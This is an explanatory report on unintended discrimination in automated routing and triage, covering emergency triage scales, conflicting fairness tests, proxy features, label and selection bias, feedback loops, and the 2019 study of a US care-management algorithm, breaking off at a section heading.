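# Bias and Unintended Discrimination in Automated Routing and Triage

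## What do automated routing and triage systems do, and when do they discriminate?

Automated routing and triage systems are programs that help decide where a person or request goes and how soon someone attends to it. Routing means sending someone to a particular queue, agent, service or level of care. Triage means ranking people by urgency or need when staff cannot see everyone at once. Hospitals use these systems to sort emergency patients, health insurers use them to select members for extra help, and companies use them to order support calls. Such a system discriminates when it puts people of one race, sex, age or other protected group at a disadvantage that the task doesn't justify. This can happen even when nobody intends it and the data doesn't record who belongs to the group.

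### From record to queue

A health system may use a model to help decide whether a patient with diabetes and heart failure joins a care programme for its sickest patients. The model uses the patient's records to produce a risk score, which ranks the patient against others. Because places are limited, staff work down from the top of the ranking or set a cutoff, and a doctor may review the list before anyone enrols. Patients who are selected get extra help, while the rest get ordinary care. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) describes a US programme of this type whose model predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for health needs.

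In an emergency department the same steps take minutes. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). A nurse works through four questions in order:

- Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
- Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
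- How many types of resource, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? Two or more make level 3, one makes level 4 and none makes level 5. Two blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two.
- Are the vital signs outside the normal range? If so, the nurse reconsiders and may raise the urgency.

The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales assign a waiting time to each level, but the ESI does not, so a level-3 patient's wait depends on how crowded the department is.

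Software can now suggest a patient's triage level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three US emergency departments adopted. Some of the researchers work for the tool's maker. The tool uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, will need emergency surgery, or will need admission. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the probability of intensive care or surgery is high enough, and otherwise uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds and can overrule it. High-acuity patients go straight to evaluation and low-acuity patients commonly go to a fast track, so patients in the middle of the scale wait longer. After the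 departments adopted the tool, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%.

A telephone company might score customer-service callers by how much they are likely to spend next year. Callers with high scores would reach an experienced agent within a minute, while everyone else would wait for whoever is free. Nobody's health is at stake, but the system has the parts already described: data, a score, a cutoff, too few agents, and a supervisor who can move a caller up.

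Human review can make a model's results more or less fair. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that reviewers accept a model's advice more readily for some groups than for others, which can produce a wider gap than the score alone would, though a reviewer's discretion can also narrow one. Human decisions were also unequal before the software came. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits that nurses had triaged in 21 Californian hospitals. By the study's definitions, nurses got 32.2% of visits wrong, assigning too much urgency (overtriage) in 28.9% and too little (undertriage) in 3.3%. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients.

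Findings like these do not transfer easily between settings. Sax and colleagues found a slightly lower risk of undertriage for adults whose main language was not English. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026), which covers behavioural-health visits, reports a higher unadjusted rate of undertriage for families who preferred Spanish (10.4% of visits) than for those who preferred English (8.3%).

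### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The telephone company would discriminate directly if it sent callers to the slow queue because they were over 65. Indirect discrimination works through a rule that applies to everybody. Under section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, such a rule is discriminatory if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the person complaining, at a particular disadvantage, and its user cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. US law calls a similar idea disparate impact.

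Amazon's choice of areas for free same-day delivery shows how a rule that doesn't mention race can still discriminate. The company gave priority to US postcodes with many members of Prime, its paid subscription. De-Arteaga and colleagues recount that the rule shut out predominantly Black neighbourhoods, in some cases even though every surrounding neighbourhood had the service.

A gap in outcomes is a reason to start an inquiry, but people disagree about whether the gap is justified. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, trace part of this disagreement to two aims within anti-discrimination law. The first is to stop decision-makers from treating individuals differently because of their group, and the second is to reduce the inequality in status between groups. Fair procedures can meet the first aim without meeting the second, and both biased and unbiased decisions can produce unequal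 results.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give a case where a large gap seems defensible. They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 US adults and applied the same rule to everyone, offering screening above a risk of 1.5%, where earlier research suggests that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The rule selects 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients, because more Asian patients are at risk. To screen the same share of each group, a clinic would have to test White patients with risks between about 1% and 1.5%, for whom screening does more harm than good, and turn away Asian patients with risks between 1.5% and about 2.5%, who would benefit.

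Unlike screening, most queues have a fixed number of places. The same researchers simulated a city that spends $10,000 on rides to court, where Black residents' rides cost more because they live farther from the courthouse. Spending the money to get as many people to court as possible produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produces 710. When the researchers asked 144 Americans to choose an allocation, only 19% picked the one with the most appearances. An organisation that has shown its allocation is efficient therefore still has to argue that it is justified.

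### Four tests of fairness

Researchers have turned these intuitions into tests. In these tests, A is a person's group (a or b), and Y = 1 means that the person's need or risk is real. S is the score, and D = 1 means that the system selects the person.

**Equal selection rates.** The system selects the same share of each group: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). Statisticians call this statistical parity. It doesn't depend on Y, so it doesn't account for real differences in need.

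Two groups have **equal error rates** when they have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the need who are selected, so the first condition is P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b). The false-negative rate is the share of people with the need who are missed, so the second condition is P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = b).

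**Calibration** means that people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome in both groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) for every score s. If 30% of the White patients with a score of 7 turn out to be seriously ill, so do 30% of the Black patients with a score of 7.

**Unchanged decisions in a paired test.** The system makes the same decision on two copies of a case x that differ only in the group marker: D(x, a) = D(x, b). The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a stricter criterion, counterfactual fairness, which also changes whatever the characteristic has caused in the person's life. It requires a causal model of race or sex, and researchers dispute whether anyone can build a valid one.

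Tests of error rates and calibration both depend on Y being correct. If the records use a proxy, such as cost instead of illness, a system can pass either test on those records and still misjudge how ill people are.

### Why the tests conflict

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, and that when reoffending rates differ the second fact leads to unequal errors. The proof rests on one identity:

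FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who have the need (Y = 1). FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who have the need, P(Y = 1 | D = 1). The identity follows from counting correct and mistaken selections. The system correctly selects a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct selection there are (1 − PPV) / PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the share of the group selected by mistake by the share without the need, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate.

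Suppose two groups of 2,000 people have base rates of 40% and 20%, and the system has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.25 in both.

| | Group with 40% base rate | Group with 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with the need | 800 | 400 |
| Correctly selected | 600 | 300 |
| Selected by mistake | 150 | 75 |
| People without the need | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate | 12.5% | 4.7% |

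This system is not designed to treat the groups differently. In both groups, it misses the same share of people in need, and 80% of its selections are correct. Yet people without the need are more than two and a half times as likely to be selected in the first group as in the second. Raising the second group's false-positive rate to the first group's 12.5% would result in 200 mistaken selections alongside the 300 correct ones, reducing its PPV to 60%. Selection rates also differ, at 37.5% in the first group and 18.75% in the second.

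Equal PPV at a cutoff is related to calibration but is a different condition. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can have unequal PPVs when the scores above the cutoff are distributed differently in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied calibration in the strict sense that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of having the need. They added two conditions that extend equal error rates to scores: people with the need must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

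A few lines of algebra show why. Let x₁ be the average score of people in a group who have the need, and x₀ the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₀, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = x₀ / (1 − x₁). If both groups have the same x₁ and x₀, they must also have the same p. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x₁ = 1 and x₀ = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their result holds for any way of assigning scores, so it also applies to scores assigned by a panel of doctors or judges.

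The paired test can also conflict with calibration. A diabetes model that doesn't use race as an input automatically passes a paired test for race. But Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1.15% from such a model, the actual rate was close to 2%, which is above the screening threshold. A model that corrected this error would fail the paired test, because it would have to give different predictions for two patients who differed only in recorded race.

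### Help, delay and scrutiny

No system can pass every test, so somebody has to decide which failures matter, and that depends on how selection affects people. Paulus and Kent call a prediction "positively polar" when people want to rank high, as they do for an organ transplant or a place on a disease-management programme, and "negatively polar" when a high rank leads to coercion, such as a child-abuse investigation or quarantine.

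If selection in the earlier example of two groups of 2,000 means a place on a care programme, the people with a grievance are the sick people the system missed, who make up 25% of the sick in each group. The unequal false-positive rates mostly mean that some healthier people got help they needed less, which does real harm if the places run out. If selection means a fraud investigation, the same numbers look much worse, because innocent members of one group face investigation far more often than innocent members of the other.

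When a triage system decides how long patients wait, errors in either direction cause harm. Undertriage leaves a sick patient in the waiting room, and overtriage takes up beds and staff that other patients need. Sax and colleagues caution that reducing one may increase the other, so an emergency department has to compare both rates across groups. Comparing error rates is more straightforward for a speech recogniser on a telephone line. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that such comparisons are informative when there is no reason to expect the task to be harder for one group, as with transcribing speech, but much less informative when the groups' underlying risks differ.

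Some medical decisions have no generally preferred outcome, because patient and doctor both want the right answer and an error in either direction does harm. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines one such case, a calculator that estimates whether a feverish child under two has a urinary infection. It recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable, when the risk is above 2%. An early version used being Black as a predictor. The 2022 version replaced race with the length of the fever and any earlier infection, which narrowed the gap between Black and other children in the share of infections caught. Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a catheter recommendation with the new version and 7 lost one.

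Anderson and colleagues then estimated how much the decisions benefited the children. The old version scored 0.9504 and the new one 0.9499. The gap between the groups on this measure roughly halved, from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant. They conclude that a model can do better on a fairness test without improving outcomes for patients. However, the sample was small enough that a real improvement could have gone undetected. They also based their values on what an insurer or patient would pay for each sequence of events, which is a rough measure of how much a missed infection harms a child.

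## How can a model that never sees race treat racial groups differently?

Developers often leave race out of a model so that it will treat racial groups alike, but the other inputs can still reveal race. Inputs that do this, such as a postcode or the wording of a nurse's note, are called proxy features. The model may also be trained to predict a proxy label, which is an outcome that stands in for the real target, such as spending instead of illness. This can lead to unequal treatment if the proxy label is a less accurate measure of the target for one group than for another. People often confuse proxy features with proxy labels, but they need different remedies, since removing race from the inputs does not correct a faulty label.

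### How other inputs reveal race

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) gives two examples of proxy features from emergency departments. A patient's type of insurance can indicate socioeconomic status, and arrival by ambulance can indicate access to healthcare. Either may differ by race. A proxy feature can still belong in a model if it is medically relevant. The triage tool that Levin and colleagues describe uses means of arrival as an input, and people who come by ambulance are often sicker.

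A model can also infer race by combining weak clues. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, collected nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and New York, and deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". They trained models to predict each patient's self-reported race from the remaining text. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

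Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle-cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others were harder to excuse. Mentions of bruising and redness predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should record both for everyone. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race only lowered the Boston AUC to 0.73.

The researchers also showed ten of the notes to 42 doctors, who identified race correctly 54% of the time. This figure can't be fairly compared with the model's accuracy, because the researchers had picked four notes that the model got wrong and two that it was unsure about. But the doctors said about three-quarters of their answers were complete guesses, which suggests that a doctor reviewing such a model's advice would not notice if the model had inferred race.

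Inferring race does no harm by itself, but it can let a model reproduce unfairness in the decisions it is trained on. Adam and colleagues assigned an imaginary condition at random to half of 4,028 Boston patients, and simulated clinicians who treated it more often in White patients than in Black patients. They then trained a model to predict the treatment decisions from the patients' notes, without giving it their race. When the clinicians' treatment rates differed by 10 percentage points, the model's recommendations differed by 3 points. When the clinicians' rates differed by 30 points, the model's differed by nearly 10. The model's gap was smaller than the clinicians' because race can be inferred only imperfectly from the notes.

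### How spending understates illness

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest, where the mismatch differs between groups. Random recording errors that affect everyone equally are not label bias.

A little arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose a patient has N illnesses, and the health system spends an amount a_g on each illness of a patient in group g. The patient's spending is then a_g × N. A care programme admits everyone whose predicted spending is at least c. A patient gets in if

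a_g × N ≥ c, which means N ≥ c / a_g

When a group has less spending per illness, its members need more illnesses to reach a spending cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is $8,000 and spending per illness is $2,000 in group A and $1,600 in group B, perhaps because people in group B find it harder to see a doctor. People in group B then need five illnesses to qualify, compared with four in group A.

| Illnesses | Spending in group A | Spending in group B |
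|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| 4 | $8,000 (admitted) | $6,400 |
| 5 | $10,000 (admitted) | $8,000 (admitted) |

Group A needs four illnesses and group B needs five, even though the model predicts every patient's spending perfectly.

A model can treat racial groups differently without seeing race if it predicts spending and one group spends less for the same illnesses. If patients have the same illnesses next year as last year, past spending predicts future spending exactly. A patient in group B with four illnesses cost $6,400 last year, gets a score of $6,400 and misses the cutoff. The score already reflects group B's lower spending, so telling the model who belongs to group B would not change it. The score is also perfectly calibrated for spending, since patients with a score of $8,000 in either group go on to cost $8,000. Only counting illnesses reveals the problem, because patients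 in group B have 25% more of them at every score. The US care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 predicted cost in this way.

Label bias requires some input that differs between equally sick members of the two groups. If the model's only input were the true number of illnesses, and the groups were the same size and equally ill, it would predict the average of $1,800 per illness for everybody. Both groups would then need five illnesses to qualify. Adding race would make the spending predictions more accurate and bring back the gap between the groups. But health records seldom contain the true count, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file.

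Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this interaction by deliberately corrupting training labels. In a set of chest X-rays, they relabelled some of the women with disease as healthy and left the test data unchanged. Before the change, the rates at which the model caught disease in men and women differed by 1 percentage point. Relabelling 20% of the sick women widened the gap to 9 points, and relabelling all of them widened it to 48. The X-rays revealed a patient's sex almost perfectly, so the model could learn to call women healthy while still catching disease in men.

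In an employment dataset whose inputs revealed much less about race, relabelling every employed person in the minority group as unemployed widened the gap only from 5 points to 9. The model couldn't easily tell the groups apart, and its predictions got worse for both. Real label errors are messier than these, so the experiments are better evidence of how proxy features amplify label bias than of how much label bias exists.

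Label bias can overstate a group's risk as well as understate its need. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to be arrested as often there, so that person has probably offended less. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending itself, a model that uses addresses will correctly rate that person as more likely to be arrested again, but a court that reads the score as a risk of offending will wrongly treat the person less likely to offend as the higher risk.

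### Diabetes that no doctor has diagnosed

When a label measures spending instead of illness, *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* calls the mismatch a "construct gap". A label can also measure the right thing but miss it more often in one group, which the paper calls "label measurement bias".

Diabetes is a good test of this because a blood test can find cases that doctors have missed. The national survey that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used for their screening model includes blood test results and participants' answers on whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. The researchers trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race, then compared its scores with a fuller label that counted anyone with either a diagnosis or a blood test showing diabetes. The scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

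This model had race as an input, so leaving race out can't explain the result. Access to care is probably at least part of the reason, because people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to get a diagnosis. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) supports this explanation. In data from the same survey, a model that adjusts for the effect of health insurance on diagnosis predicted true diabetes better than ordinary regressions did. However, diagnosis records alone can't show how large the adjustment should be.

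Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' race-blind model used the fuller label, but it underestimated Asian patients' risk because it lacked information about race. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) reports that the problem remained after researchers added other factors, including family history. Adding race corrects this error but not the one caused by using doctors' diagnoses as the label.

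### Recorded outcomes and real ones

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers a general way to look for such problems. It uses Y* for the outcome that decision-makers care about and Y for the outcome in the data. Anyone who trains a model on Y assumes some relationship between the two, usually that they are the same. Checking the model against more records of Y can't test that assumption, because Y* isn't in the records.

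One way to think about this is the Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work by Chouldechova and others. The test is to imagine a model that predicts Y perfectly and consider what would still worry you. In the spending example, the whole gap between four illnesses and five would remain.

Their framework lists five reasons why Y can mislead. Outcome measurement error covers both the spending and the diabetes cases. The other four arise when a decision can affect the outcome, as triage decisions usually do:

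- **Intervention effects:** the help that people received changed what happened to them.
- **Selective labels:** the outcome is only known for people who got a particular decision.
- **Selection bias:** past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so some groups are over- or under-represented in the outcome data.
- **Confounding:** something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome.

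*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known intervention effect. A hospital gave pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressive treatment, so they survived more often than other patients, and models trained on the records rated them as low-risk. A triage system that used those ratings would make them wait. Death is the right outcome to predict here, and the hospital recorded it correctly, so this is not label bias. The problem is that the records show these patients' risk with the extra treatment, while a triage nurse needs to know their risk without it.

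### Missing tests and missing records

When two patients are equally sick, one may still have a fuller record. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage level at two US hospitals. At the Boston hospital, White patients were more likely than Black patients to have a blood culture, which can reveal a serious infection (10.3% against 9.5%), and a complete blood count (63.0% against 61.3%). They were less likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage (17.2% against 19.3%). The Michigan hospital showed similar differences. The differences are small and vary in direction, so a model for infections and a model for heart attacks could err in opposite directions.

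The effect of missing test results depends on how developers treat them. Many developers count untested patients as healthy, including some who build models to predict sepsis. If doctors test one group less than equally sick people in another, the data will wrongly label more of that group's sick patients as healthy, which is a form of label bias. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, worked out when this makes a model rank one group less accurately. Undertesting doesn't have this effect if the missing tests would all have been negative. It also doesn't if both groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same risk for any given characteristics, because the model then cannot tell the groups apart. Chang and colleagues consider such similarity unlikely in practice.

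The group that gets more tests may not be getting the right number either. In *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024) examined 3.7 million emergency visits that ended in a diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting. They found that Black patients had lower odds of getting related tests than White patients, and they suggest that White patients may be getting more unnecessary tests.

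Missing tests can also change a patient's place in a queue, even when the outcome labels are fine. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines an update that added useful test data to a model at two hospitals. The new version caught more patients overall, but patients without the test dropped below those who had it on the alert list, even though their condition hadn't changed. If doctors order the test less often for one group, that group will lose places. A better label wouldn't fix this because the problem is in the inputs.

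Whole records can be missing too. Chen and colleagues report that in the US, uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than privately insured White patients to have a primary care provider who keeps electronic records. Even when information is available, it can be less useful for some patients. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of a symptom checker that asks about a "red rash". The question helps to identify illness on some skin colours but not on others, so patients whose illness it misses may be sent to a less urgent service.

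### Small samples

A model may also work badly for a group because its training data include few examples of that group. Chen and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney injury that was developed from the records of 703,782 adults, of whom only 6.38% were women. The model performed worse for women. A hospital that used it to decide which patients a kidney specialist should see first would rank women less reliably than men.

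A model can treat racial groups differently even when its training sample matches the population. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, and a large group counts for more in the average. If an illness has different symptoms in a small group, a simple model may learn mostly the large group's symptoms.

More data can help when a sample is small, but it doesn't correct label bias. Adding a million patients from group B to the spending example would make the estimate of $1,600 per illness very precise, but those patients would still need five illnesses to qualify.

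Ceccon and colleagues think that researchers worry too much about small samples. They removed the disadvantaged group from the training data in eight comparisons across seven datasets, and the gap in correct positive predictions grew by a statistically significant amount in only two. When they removed all women from the X-ray training data, the gap between men and women rose from 1 percentage point to 6. When they instead labelled all the sick women healthy, the gap was 48 points. This is good evidence that bad labels can do more damage than leaving a group out of the data, but it doesn't show that small samples are harmless where a disease looks different in different groups. Ceccon and colleagues also treated each dataset's original labels as correct, including records of reoffending, which may contain label bias.

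### Outcomes that nobody observes

Labels are selective when an outcome becomes known only after a favourable decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Even if every recorded repayment is accurate and there is no label bias, the records cover only people the bank approved, so they are a poor basis for judging the next applicant.

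In medicine, an outcome may become known only if a doctor orders a test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that use an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients whose hearts aren't getting enough blood. Confirming this requires a test in which doctors pass a catheter to the heart. The researchers trained three models on patients who had the test, using a stent or bypass operation within ten days as the label. Among tested patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, they predicted serious heart problems and deaths over the next 30 days with AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

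A made-up example shows how a model can do worse than chance. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have normal ECGs, and 50 of them have heart disease that an ECG can't detect. Doctors use symptoms and blood tests to decide whom to send for the invasive test, and they choose 30 of those 50 and 38 of the other 950.

| Patients with normal ECGs | Total | With heart disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 68 | 30 | 44% |
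| Untested | 932 | 20 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A model trained on the 68 tested patients assigns a 44% risk to patients with a normal ECG. If doctors also test everyone with an abnormal ECG and find disease in 30% of them, the model will rank patients with normal ECGs as higher risk than those with abnormal ones. Its estimates are right for tested patients but badly wrong for the untested patients an emergency department needs it to assess.

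The switch from operations to later heart problems might explain some of the drop in performance, since such problems can have other causes, but it can't easily explain all of it. Models trained on types of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. The study didn't compare racial groups. But if doctors are slower to send one group for the test, more of that group's disease will be among the untested patients, where these models did worst.

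### When today's queue becomes tomorrow's data

Suppose two districts each have ten serious building faults a month. The city's only inspector always goes to the district with more confirmed faults on record, and finds all ten. If one district starts with six recorded faults and the other with five, they will have 126 and five after a year. Every record is accurate and the districts are equally dangerous, yet a model that learns from these records will keep sending the inspector to the same district.

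In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and Friedler (2017) proved that a similar loop can occur when software sends police to areas where officers have already found crime. Patrols return to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Crime reports from residents weaken the loop but don't remove it.

Feedback can start from a chance difference and grows each time someone retrains the model, whereas label bias can be fully present on the first day. Label bias can also start a feedback loop. Guerdan and colleagues note that a medical programme may improve patients' health while raising their costs. In the spending example, group A patients who got into the programme with four illnesses could then look even more expensive the next year, while equally sick group B patients who were left out would not.

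*Scaling the Queue* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in a prototype system for sorting complaints to New York City. The system's decisions would create the records for training its next version, so areas with few escalated complaints could get less and less attention. This is a prediction, and nobody has measured the loop in use. The prototype's complaint classifiers also failed on 2020 data that its developers had held back for testing.

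Some feedback loops bypass the training data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by what the decision changes: who uses the system, what those people are like, what their records show, what happens to them, or which cases enter the training data. Non-native speakers may give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, which leaves its developers with even less of their speech. A lender that charges someone more because they look risky makes the loan harder to repay, which makes the predicted default more likely.

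Feedback loops can also reduce bias. If a lender approves someone whose credit score is too low and that person repays, the score goes up. According to *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026), whether an early error fades or persists depends on how decisions affect people's welfare and on which outcomes get recorded. An applicant the lender rejects has no loan to repay and so can't show that the score was wrong.

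## What did the 2019 study of a US care-management algorithm find, and does it hold up?

The best-known case of label bias is an algorithm that US hospitals bought to help them choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about right for both groups. The bias arose because the algorithm predicted spending, while hospitals used its scores to judge need. The algorithm's maker later repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. The central finding has held up well, but the study's most quoted number, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, is easy to misread.

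### The hospital and its scores

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital to study its primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All were covered by risk-based contracts, in which insurers pass some of the financial risk of patients' care to the hospital. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race or ethnicity. The hospital gave patients a new score each year, so the researchers counted in patient-years, meaning one patient's data for one calendar year. There were 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. Of the sample, 71.2% had commercial insurance and 28.8% had Medicare, the federal programme that mainly serves people over 65.

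The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

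The algorithm calculated a score from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers deliberately left race out. The algorithm was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Researchers who study commercial algorithms usually see only the outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later health, so they could explain the bias as well as detect it. They took no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until they had finished the analysis. They could not publish the patients' records, but they released their code and a synthetic dataset that imitates the real one, which other researchers have since re-analysed.

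### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile, where the hospital identified patients automatically, Black patients had on average 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8).

A count of conditions doesn't measure their severity, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. At a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier clinical trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimated that the blood pressure gap corresponds to a 7.6% difference in mortality and the HbA1c gap to a 30% difference.

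The programme could have distorted these comparisons, because it was meant to improve the health of people with high scores. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

Several common fairness checks would not have revealed the problem. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' at the 50th. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate. Anyone who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

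A check of the algorithm's cost predictions would have been just as reassuring. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore calibrated for cost but not for health:

E[C | R = r, Black] ≈ E[C | R = r, White]

E[H | R = r, Black] > E[H | R = r, White]

Here R is the score, C is the patient's cost in the year the algorithm was predicting, H is the number of active chronic conditions in that year, and E means the average.

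### Less spending for the same illnesses

Black patients at this hospital cost only 12% more than White patients on average ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540), even though they were much sicker, with 58% more active conditions (1.90 compared with 1.20).

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower. Part of this gap could arise because some illnesses are cheaper to treat than others. When the researchers also held the specific illnesses constant, the gap shrank to $1,144. This is the more cautious figure, though news reports and later papers tend to repeat the larger one.

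Black patients had lower costs than White patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. They went to the emergency department 0.35 times a year on average, compared with 0.19 for White patients, but had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94). One would expect this pattern if Black patients were getting treatment later, although the figures don't prove that they were.

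Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad causes. People with less money may struggle to get to a clinic, take time off work or find childcare. Race can also affect care more directly, through discrimination, doctors' perceptions of Black patients and those patients' distrust of the health system. The researchers cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

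The study doesn't measure how much each cause contributes, but any of them would lower Black patients' scores. *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), submitted as written evidence to the US Senate, extends the argument to poorer, rural and less-educated patients, who also get less care than they need.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer have described the underlying mistake as predicting one thing while hoping for another. The hospital hoped to find people with high future health needs, but as Obermeyer points out, health datasets contain no variable called "future health needs", so the developers predicted spending instead. That looked reasonable because sick people do cost more.

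### Where the 46.5% comes from

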